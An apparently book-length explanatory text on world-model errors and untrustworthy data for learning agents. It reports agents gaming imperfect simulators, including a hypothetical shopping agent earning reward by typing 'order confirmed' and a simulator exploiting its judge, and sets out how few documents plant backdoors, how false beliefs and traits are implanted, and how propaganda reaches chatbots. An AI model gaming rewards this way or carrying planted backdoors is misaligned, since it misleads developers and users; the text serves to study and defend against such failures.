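The forager can overrate the route she chooses even when her model is right on average. Suppose she compares 100 routes that are all worth 10, and her estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking route will appear to be worth about 12.5. The overestimate grows as she compares more routes. With 10,000, the best-looking one will appear to be worth nearly 14.

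The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber, whose agent had to dodge fireballs in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They trained a world model on 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained the agent entirely inside that model.

In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved so that it vanished. This didn't work in the real game, where monsters fire however the agent moves. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the agent could also read the model's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

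The researchers made the tricks harder to use by adding randomness. The model predicts several possible futures with a probability for each, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how often it picks an unlikely one. If the model gives a monster a 10 per cent chance of firing, the monster fires about 16 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.3, 10 per cent at 1, about 1 per cent at 0.5, and practically never at 0.1.

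| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the real game, the agents with nearly perfect imagined scores did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent didn't need a trick to score well in the model, because the imagined monsters never fired whatever it did. At 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the model, because it had practised on a harder version. At 1.30, the model was so unpredictable that the agent learned less.

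Of the agents in the table, the one with the highest imagined score did worst in the real game. The researchers therefore had to test the agents in the real game to find the best temperature.

### When the imagined reward is wrong

In the simulation lemma, ε_R is the *largest* error in any reward, so one bad reward can do great harm even though reward errors have only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). If a simulator gives a reward of 1 for a single worthless action that the agent can repeat, ε_R is 1 and the bound allows the agent to lose everything. For the same reason, a checker that is right 99 per cent of the time doesn't protect the agent if training leads it to the cases the checker gets wrong.

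Suppose a shopping agent practises in a language-model simulator that counts a task as done whenever the agent writes "order confirmed" in the search box. In eight attempts at one task, the agent shops properly in seven and succeeds in three of them. In the eighth, it writes the phrase and gets a reward of 1. GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, gives this attempt an advantage of +1, while the other seven average −0.14. Training therefore makes the phrase more likely, and it appears more often in each later batch.

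Something similar happened when the Qwen team's simulator learned to raise its score with reassuring phrases. The simulator was exploiting its judge, so this is weaker evidence that agents will exploit a simulator. But the same kind of training rewards both, so we should expect agents to exploit simulators too.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Another remedy is to make the agent avoid situations where the model is likely to be wrong. MBPO trains several networks on different random samples of the real data and picks one at random for each imagined step, so a strategy that exploits one network's errors fails most of the time.

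*MOPO* (2020) goes further and subtracts a penalty from the imagined reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is for agents that have only a fixed set of recordings and can't correct the model by acting. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that the aim is to make the policy's score in the penalised model a lower bound on its real score. If u is a valid estimate, the agent should do about as well as the best policy that keeps to states and actions where u is small.

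Suppose a familiar route has a predicted reward of 6 and a u of 0.5, while a new one has a predicted reward of 10 and a u of 3. With λ = 1, the routes score 5.5 and 7, so the agent takes the new one. With λ = 2, they score 5 and 4, so it stays on the familiar route. If the bridge on the new route has collapsed, the larger penalty has protected the agent, but if the prediction was right, the agent has received 4 less reward than it would have on the new route. The recordings alone are often not enough to determine which λ is better.

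This caution can hurt performance in practice. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) remarks that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings it learns from include experts. The penalty could still be worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses it to train policies for real robots.

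MOPO's estimate of u is also crude. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, and u is the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. MOPO would therefore penalise a fair die roll even if every network had the odds exactly right. Too small a penalty is more dangerous. This can happen because networks with the same design and the same recordings can all be confidently wrong about an action nobody recorded, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

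### Strong agents with weak world models

An agent can play well even though its world model is poor. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained five agents that learn in imagination: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. In Pong, each player moves a paddle to return a ball, and scores run from −21 to 21. The researchers froze each agent's finished world model and trained a new policy inside it from scratch, using that agent's own learning method.

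| Agent | Its own policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

All five new policies lost badly in the real game. The researchers also had a separate policy, trained in real Pong, play inside the frozen models. The ball vanished or turned round in mid-air, a paddle disappeared, and one model ignored the player's actions. But the generated games looked consistent when the original policies played.

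The problem also occurs in games other than Pong. Across the 26 games of the Atari benchmark, the new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The researchers left out DIAMOND because a single game would have taken more than two weeks of computing. They ran each agent only once per game, so chance may explain individual results, but it is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

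Lu and colleagues suggest that during ordinary training the model only has to be accurate near what the policy is currently doing, because the agent keeps playing the real game and the new data keeps correcting the model. To test this, they trained the original agents for 50% longer and froze the model at different points. DreamerV3 scored 1.0 with a model that kept learning but only −19 to −21 with a frozen one. DIAMOND's score fell from 20.8 to between 11.4 and 16.2. But Simulus did better with a frozen model, and STORM did worse only when its model was frozen early. Continual correction can therefore explain only part of the gap.

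The ball's small size may be part of the problem. If it covers 2 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 image, a model that leaves it out still gets 99.95 per cent of the image right. When the researchers added a separate penalty for errors in the ball's pixels, average scores in a related test rose by 6 to 12 points for four of the models and stayed at −21 for STORM, but every average remained below zero. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same test to choose the strength of the penalty. With DreamerV3, the other two strengths they tried made the policy worse.

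An agent's high score is poor evidence that its model would make a good simulator for training another agent, because a policy that starts from scratch will try many things that the finished model predicts badly. Dreamer 4 improved its policy inside a frozen model, but that policy started by imitating human players, and a penalty kept it close to their play.

### Values from states that can't occur

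Short rollouts rely on the estimated value of the last imagined state, and that estimate may be meaningless. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) calls this the hallucinated value problem. A model may predict a state that the agent can never reach. Real experience never corrects that state's value, so it stays at whatever the network produced, and the agent then uses it to update the values of real states when it learns from imagined steps.

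In the corridor with cells A, B and C, a goal worth 1 and γ = 0.9, the correct value of A is 0.81 and that of B is 0.9. Suppose the model predicts every reward correctly, and its only mistake is to predict that the step from B leads into a cell inside the wall. Suppose also that the network happens to give that cell a value of 5. Each imagined step from B then moves B's value towards 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the agent takes ten imagined steps from B for every real one, with small updates, B's value settles at about 4.2, and A's value then moves towards 3.8.

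Hallucinated values could also explain why branching rollouts did so badly in Wong's predator game.

Planning backwards by one step avoids this problem, as van Hasselt and colleagues argued. But if the agent imagines a second step back, it updates that state using the value of another imagined state, and the problem can return. Aminmansour and colleagues therefore add up the rewards along the whole chain and take the final value from the real state where the planning began.

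"Hallucinating Value" compares forward and backward planning, each with one-step and multi-step updates. In BorderWorld, an environment built for the study to produce hallucinated values, every version except multi-step backward planning failed when the model was imperfect. That version also did better on three standard tasks, but those results are weaker evidence for the paper's explanation. Multi-step updates also spread rewards through the states faster, which could help even without hallucinated values.

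Backward models can become inaccurate when the agent's policy changes, because the most likely previous state depends on the policy, even though the result of an action doesn't. For example, if the forager starts using the north path, people who meet her at the bridge should change their guess about where she came from. The researchers partly avoided this problem by collecting the model's data under a fixed policy, which a learning agent normally can't do.

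### Teammates who have changed

A model can also become wrong because other agents learn. Suppose two foragers share a wood, and one plans her day assuming the other always starts in the north. If he has since switched to the south, she'll practise for a situation that no longer occurs.

*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) describes teams of agents that train separately in a shared world model. Each agent imagines its teammates acting as the model predicts, which may be how they behaved thousands of steps ago. Performance dipped during training and then recovered. The researchers suspect that the model had temporarily fallen behind the agents' changing policies, but they didn't test this.

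The two remedies were to train the model more often on recent experience and to use a separate network to predict what each teammate will do now. Rollouts can still start from old states, because the model can simulate how the current teammates would act there.

| Task | Full system | Without priority for recent experience | Without teammate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 marines | 83.0 | 74.0 | 65.0 |
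| StarCraft, 8 marines | 65.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| StarCraft, many banelings | 74.0 | 59.0 | 0.0 |
| Cooperative Pong | 54.5 | 52.1 | 56.3 |

The StarCraft figures are percentages of battles won, and the Pong figures are average rewards. Teammate prediction matters in large battles where the agents must coordinate, but not in Pong, where each player mostly needs to watch the ball. The evidence for prioritising recent experience is weaker. It added 15 points in the baneling battle, but the full system's win rate there was 74 per cent in this experiment and 86 per cent in the paper's main results. That 12-point difference is almost as large as the apparent gain from prioritising recent experience.

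### Training a model on its own output

In all these cases, the world model learns from real data. If developers instead train each new model on the output of the last, the errors enter the training data. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

Suppose an agent has made 100 real trips to a mountain road and found it open on 20. Its model imagines 100 new trips with a 20 per cent chance that the road is open on each. The agent then throws away the old data, fits a new model to the imagined trips, and repeats the process. If the road happens to be open on 23 imagined trips, the next model starts from 23 per cent, and the agent no longer has the real data to correct it.

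If p is the agent's estimate of the chance that the road is open, each round reduces p(1 − p) by 1 per cent on average. After 500 rounds, nearly every such agent will be certain that the road is always open or always closed, with about one in five believing it is always open. Rare events disappear first. If a rockslide happens on one trip in a hundred, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 imagined trips include none. In that case, the next model gives rockslides a probability of zero, and so does every later model.

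Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that keeping the real data prevents this. Suppose the agent adds each batch of imagined trips to the old data instead of replacing it. The second batch makes up half of the data, the third makes up a third, and so on, so each can move the estimate less than the one before. The variance of all the later movement adds up to at most

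(1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …) × p(1 − p)/n

where n is the number of trips in a batch. The sum in brackets is about 0.645, so with 100 trips per batch the standard deviation stays near 3 percentage points however long the agent continues.

The two results don't conflict, because one describes replacing the data and the other describes adding to it. In an intermediate case, the agent has room for only 100 trips, so it keeps 10 real ones, two of them open, and replaces the other 90 with newly imagined ones each time. The estimate can never reach 0 or 100 per cent, but it keeps varying by 8 or 9 points around 20 per cent.

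Keeping old data only stops the model from getting worse. If the agent's first 100 trips were unlucky, it still needs new real trips to correct its estimate.

Like Dyna, MBPO avoids collapse because its world model trains only on real steps, although most of the policy's training data is imagined. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical ratio of 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one, and calls the real steps essential anchors against the model's errors. An agent can keep such a ratio because it logs which steps were real. Developers who collect text from the web often have no such record, so they may discard real data or train on generated text without knowing it.

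## How can communicated data be false or manipulated?

The neighbour who tells the forager that the bridge is down may be mistaken or lying. Someone else may be writing from the neighbour's phone. Or the message may be true but leave out an important fact. An agent that learns from others faces the same four problems, and a check that detects one can miss another.

| What fails | Does the source's record reveal it? | Does an independent second source? | Does checking the statement itself? |
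|---|---|---|---|
| An honest source is mistaken | Only if the source is often wrong | Usually | Yes |
| A source lies | Not if it has been honest until now | Yes, unless the two share a motive | Yes |
| Somebody takes over a trusted channel | No, and the good record makes the false message more convincing | Yes, if it uses a different channel | Yes |
| A source selects true statements | No, because its past statements were true | Only if it looked at what the first source left out | No |

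Selection is hard to catch because the source never says anything false. Suppose a good valve passes 90 per cent of pressure tests and a bad one passes half. A supplier tells the pumping station's agent about ten tests, all of which the valve passed. If the agent thought good and bad equally likely, and assumes there were no other tests, it will be 99.7 per cent sure that the valve is good. But if the supplier ran 20 tests and mentioned only ten passes, the agent should be only 63 per cent sure, because a bad valve would pass at least ten of 20 tests 59 per cent of the time. Looking up the ten reported tests in the laboratory's records would not help, so the agent has to ask how many tests the supplier ran.

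Real cases often combine several of these problems. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, Wikipedia contributors steadily cited sites belonging to Pravda, a network that spreads pro-Kremlin claims. Some of them may have been honest. A model that trains on Wikipedia then receives the network's claims from a source with a good reputation.

### How few documents it takes

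*Data poisoning* means placing false or harmful material in data so that a system trained on it misbehaves. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

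The aim was to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. 250 documents were enough to make the backdoor work at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 1/620,000 of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. When the researchers planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

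Gibberish after a rare phrase is a narrow behaviour and probably easy to plant, because no other text in the training data shows the model how to continue after that phrase. A false claim about a common medicine would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning that changes a model's attitude towards a person, religion or country, and found that its success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned documents.

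A model with planted errors can still do well on ordinary tests, so a good score on a medical exam is weak evidence that a model has none. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted incorrect biomedical facts by changing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. They confirmed the result with 1,025 false facts. Because they edited the weights directly, the experiment doesn't show how much false medical text would do the same damage.

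### False facts that a model acts on

A model can repeat a false statement without using it for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on false documents does more than teach a model to repeat what they say. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all presented one false claim as true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mix. They did this for 24 false claims, one of which was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

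The researchers then gave the model tasks where the claim mattered but nobody mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Except for the most absurd claims, the model's answers were usually consistent with the false documents. Telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles lowered its belief only slightly. When a second model argued against the claim over four turns, the fine-tuned model often held its position and tried to persuade the other model. In a separate test with the reasoning model Qwen3 32B, more thinking time didn't help either.

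Belief in blatant falsehoods was less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

Slocum and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise implanted falsehoods from a smaller model's internal activity. The detectors found most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Such detectors may also miss honest mistakes as well as lies, since most honest mistakes are plausible.

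However, the 40,000 documents made up half of the fine-tuning data and were 160 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Slocum and colleagues see the method as a tool for developers, who control the training. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can implant false beliefs deeply, but not that an outsider could do it with a few web pages.

Models hold false facts less firmly when the facts are only in the prompt. In the same study, a model with the claim in its prompt used it in tasks but often gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make such beliefs firmer by training models to accept whatever facts appeared in a special part of the prompt. These models held the facts more firmly than an untrained model did, but still gave them up when a user pushed back over several turns. Models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents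 about a single fact resisted the pushback better.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unlike the documents with the false baking temperature, the training data in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, contains no false statement for a careful reader to find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a *teacher* model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a *student* model on the rest. The student is never given the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before.

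Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student sharing a base model, so they were identical before the teacher acquired its trait. This matters because the same weights affect many outputs, so training that changes one output also changes others a little. Suppose that, in a simplified network, a training step that raises the preference for cats by 1 also changes the tendency to write a certain number by k. The effect is symmetric, so a step that raises the tendency to write that number by 1 changes the preference for cats by k.

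When the teacher learns to prefer cats, its tendency to write a given number changes by k, the strength of the link between the two. A student with the same base model has the same link, so copying this change shifts its own preference for cats by k × k, or k². This can't be negative, so the student moves towards cats even if k is negative. In a student with a different base model, the link has an unrelated strength j, so the shift is kj, which is as likely to be negative as positive. With 1,000 numbers, each with a link of 0.1 or −0.1, the shifts add up to 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 for the student with the same base model. For the other student they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3 in either direction.

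Experiments mostly agree with this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated model families. For example, when a Qwen teacher had a preference for cats, its OLMo student named cats in 1.7 per cent of its answers, compared with 1.5 per cent before training.

But subliminal learning may not require the teacher and student to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of experiments with small Pythia models. When teacher and student shared a base, 97 per cent of students were more likely to name the target animal than any comparison student was, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 per cent of students were, with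 a median increase of 0.8 points, though a few of those increases were large, up to 61 points.

The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9 per cent with an empty prompt. They found transfer when they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA, the method in their title), but not when they trained all of a model's weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the claim in Nief and colleagues' title is too strong.

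A love of cats is a harmless trait for a student model to pick up from training data, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students acquired backdoors in the same way. A reviewer who reads the training data will find nothing to object to, because a list of numbers contains no claims. To judge the risk, a developer needs to know which model generated the data, what traits that model had and which base model it came from.

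### Propaganda written for chatbots

The best-known suspected case of poisoning outside the laboratory is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, as The Decoder reported. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were intended for machines and called the tactic *LLM grooming*.

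NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that a Moscow-based network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. They complained that NewsGuard had used obscure prompts and had not published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. They also objected that it had grouped answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that endorsed it. In their own test of four chatbots, 5 per cent of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news didn't cover. They concluded that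 chatbots cite Pravda because of *data voids*, which are topics with little reliable coverage, and not because Russia has successfully groomed them.

The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so the 5 per cent could easily have been different with other questions. The two explanations are also compatible, because a propagandist can look for a void and fill it, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. Their evidence still counts against the stronger claim that Pravda has changed chatbots' answers about well-covered subjects.

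Later studies found very different rates depending on the questions used. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions about claims that mainstream outlets had not covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70 per cent of answers and Mistral Large in 71 per cent, but many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent. A study by the British think tank Demos, summarised in Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, found that in 16.6 per cent of cases five models used material from a sanctioned Russian organisation in a way that could spread its propaganda.

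The largest of these studies fits neither explanation well. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. When the question was in Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0 per cent when it was in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1 per cent of these citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The assistants cited these sources most often on well-documented topics, where the data-void explanation would predict them least often. The researchers think the main cause is how assistants search for and choose sources in each language. The answers themselves were generally factual.

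We still don't know how many people see such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. But this figure is based on a series of rough estimates, the first of which treats the number of people who use chatbots for news as if it were a number of monthly visits.

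These studies mostly involve assistants that search the web, so they provide little evidence about what the models learned in training. But data voids are a serious problem for an agent that researches unusual questions. If only one website discusses a certain pump, whoever runs that website decides what the agent reads about it.

### When an agent keeps what it read

A false web page in the context window does no further harm once the conversation is over, unless the agent saves what it read. Many agents save notes for later use. Suppose the pumping agent reads on a forum that the red valve can stay open during a start, and writes this down. If it consults its notes on valves in one task out of 50, the false note affects 200 of its next 10,000 tasks.

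An agent's notes tend to become more certain as it rewrites them. "A forum user claims that the valve can stay open" may become "the valve can stay open" when the agent shortens its notes to save space. The agent then has no reason to trust the sentence less than one from the manual. It may also act on the note and record that it left the valve open "as usual", which looks like a second piece of evidence.

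When a model gives conflicting answers to the same question, chance can decide which one an agent saves. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Some answers stated the claim as fact, and others stated that there was no evidence for it. A person who asks again may notice the conflict, but an agent that asks once and saves the answer will not.

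While the false statement is only a note, an operator can persuade the agent to reject it about as easily as any other text in a prompt. The danger grows if developers later train the agent on its own records, as the OEL system does with the experience it collects from online services. The false statement can then enter the model's weights, and deleting the note or the forum post will no longer remove it.

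### Recording where data came from

A *provenance record* lists who produced a piece of data, when, and through which channel it arrived. For text from a model, it should also name the model and its base model. With this record, a developer can refuse data from a teacher with unknown traits, or at least avoid training a student with the same base model on it. This helps against subliminal learning even when nobody can find anything odd in the data or the trained model.

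Records also let an agent exclude sources. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to ignore and compared 34 answers with and without it. The excluded sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, so there is no sign the list made the answers more accurate. Other websites may have carried the same claims.

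Copying makes this hard to prevent. For example, state media publish a claim, a Pravda site republishes it, and a Wikipedia contributor cites the Pravda site. An agent that records only the page it read will list the source as Wikipedia. A useful record has to include where the claim started, but even a complete record will name the wrong author if someone has taken over a genuine account.

### Filtering and quarantine

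Filtering out suspicious documents before training makes an attacker's job harder, even if the filter misses some. If poisoning a model takes 250 documents and the filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned ones, the attacker has to place about 2,500.

Filters work best on text that looks wrong, such as gibberish or openly harmful instructions. They are less effective against plausible falsehoods and can fail completely against hidden signals. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences against their attack, and none reliably stopped it, including filters designed with exact knowledge of how it worked.

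Rewriting the data helps in some cases. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which paraphrasing the data, or shuffling the numbers in each response, destroyed the hidden signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched their overall frequencies, students in the Pythia experiments still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. With larger OLMo models, students acquired 5 to 36 per cent. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so it can't be a reliable defence for every model.

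With *quarantine*, developers hold new data back for a while before training on it, which gives other people time to notice mistakes. If Wikipedia's editors corrected 95 out of 100 false edits within a week, waiting a week would leave five in the data. Waiting would not help with a website whose owner doesn't intend to correct it.

During the waiting time, developers can train a trial copy of the model on the new data and examine it. This can reveal problems that nobody could find in the data. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the trained model sometimes detected their attack, but less often when the behaviour had a trigger. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify acquired traits from the changes in a student's weights, without seeing the training data. But a trial copy with a backdoor behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger, and the detectors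 that Slocum and colleagues built missed the most plausible falsehoods. A passed audit is therefore only moderate evidence that a batch is safe.

### Independent confirmation

An agent can also wait for a second source before it treats a claim as true. In one answer about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence. It added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could find no independent verification. An agent should save that whole answer, including the doubts.

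Current models don't do this consistently. In GDI's test, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20 per cent. The answers came from only two models. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably higher.

Confirmation can't help much in a data void, since there is no second source to check. An agent that refused to believe anything without confirmation would reject most true statements about obscure subjects, such as the manufacturer's instructions for an unusual pump. An agent can instead require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. One unconfirmed report is enough reason to close a valve as a precaution, but not to start the pump with the valve open.

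A second source doesn't automatically expose selective reporting either. Another engineer who reads the supplier's ten test results will confirm all ten. The agent has to ask the engineer to test the valve again or to find the tests the supplier didn't mention.

### Removing data later

Sometimes a developer learns that a document was false only after training on it, when deleting it no longer helps.

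More training on clean data may reduce the damage from poisoned data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the data. They didn't find a rule for predicting how long it would last. This result may not apply to false beliefs, since ordinary clean text may never mention their subject.

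The dependable way to undo training on a false document is to save a copy of the weights before each batch of training. If a false document is found in the third of ten batches, the developer restores the copy saved before that batch and repeats batches three through ten without the document. This takes a lot of compute and requires a record of which documents were in each batch. The developer must also remove every rewritten version of the document and any notes or answers the agent based on it.

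Text that never entered the weights is much easier to remove. Developers can keep doubtful reports in a file that the agent reads when needed, and train only on material that has passed their checks. The agent will then believe those reports less firmly than what it learned in training, which is an advantage if they might be false. If the forum post about the red valve is in such a file, with its source attached, the operator can delete the post and search the agent's notes for anything that cites it.

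## What happens when advice shapes the agent's own world model?

If the neighbour says that the road to the far wood is blocked, the forager can cross it off her map. Every trip she imagines from then on will go round it, whatever she plans to pick. A machine can do the same by updating its world model with advice and then using that model to choose its actions. One piece of advice can then improve many decisions if it is true, or spoil just as many if it is false.

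In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built an agent like this to study how people combine advice with their own experience. It learns simple video games made of coloured squares. The player controls the dark blue square and has to find out what the other colours do and how to win.

### Twenty guesses at the rules

The agent holds 20 candidate world models. Each is a short program with a complete set of rules, such as how each colour moves, what happens when two colours touch, and which colours must disappear for the player to win. The agent can run any of these programs as a game. If T is one of them, E is the agent's experience and L is the advice, the agent scores T by

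P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

- P(T) is the probability of the program before any evidence. It favours programs with few rules, since any two colours have only a 25 per cent chance of affecting each other.
- P(E | T) measures how well the program reproduces what happened. The agent sets the program to an earlier state of the game, repeats the action it took there, and counts how often the real result appears in 20 simulations.
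- P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed T would write this advice. The language model Llama 3.1 70B reads a description of the rules in T, and the agent uses the probability it gives to the exact message.

This is Bayes' theorem for a single report, except that the claim is a whole set of rules. Any exact message is very improbable, but only the ratios between its probabilities under different programs matter.

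A game with just five kinds of object allows more than 10²⁰ programs, so the agent can't score them all. It copies high-scoring programs, drops low-scoring ones, and tries changing one rule at a time.

### "Yellow kills you"

Suppose that touching yellow does nothing in 15 of the 20 programs, kills the player in one, and has some other effect in four, which is roughly what P(T) implies. The agent is then told "yellow kills you". If the language model assigns this message a probability 200 times as high under the program with deadly yellow as under each of the others, that program's share of the total probability rises from 1/20 to 200/219, or 91 per cent. When the agent redraws its 20 programs in proportion to their scores, about 18 will be copies of that program.

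The agent then varies the copies and tries to improve the other two programs. To pick a new rule for yellow, it averages two sets of probabilities. The first ignores the advice and gives "yellow kills the player" about 3 per cent. The second comes from the language model, which reads the advice and answers a multiple-choice question about what yellow does. If its answer gives the rule 90 per cent, the average is about 46 per cent, so the agent will soon try it. It accepts the changed program T′ with probability

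min(1, P(T′ | E, L) / P(T | E, L))

Before the advice, "nothing happens" is 27 times as probable as "yellow kills the player", because 75 per cent of pairs have no effect on each other and nine kinds of effect share the remaining 25 per cent equally. The advice favours the deadly rule by 200 to 1, so the changed program scores about seven times as high (200 ÷ 27) and the agent accepts it.

The usual form of this acceptance rule also corrects for how often the agent proposes each change, but the published formula omits that correction. If the code follows the formula, advice counts twice, once as evidence and once by influencing which changes the agent proposes.

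To act, the agent takes the program with the highest score, picks a goal such as pushing one colour into another, and simulates sequences of ten actions to find one that reaches it. This is decision-time planning, so the agent doesn't train a policy on what it imagines. But the advice still affects every plan, because the agent tests them all in the same program.

Experience can override the advice. If the agent touches yellow and survives, a program in which yellow is deadly won't reproduce that result in any of its 20 simulations, and its score will drop sharply.

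### How much the advice helped

Colas and colleagues analysed the play of 120 people, each of whom played five of the ten games. A third of them learned from experience alone, a third also read advice from an earlier human player, and a third read advice written by the model. The model played under the same conditions, with 20 runs in each.

Human advice cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. Warnings reduced deaths by 37 to 67 per cent in four of the games. In one game, players who knew they had to create a tool by combining objects found the combinations 43 to 83 per cent faster. Advice helped least in games that depend on quick reactions.

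The researchers also had the same Llama model play directly, without candidate programs or a planner. It never solved more than one level of any game, and advice didn't significantly improve its play. The model could presumably interpret "avoid yellow" equally well in both setups, so the benefit of advice must depend on having a way to turn it into moves.

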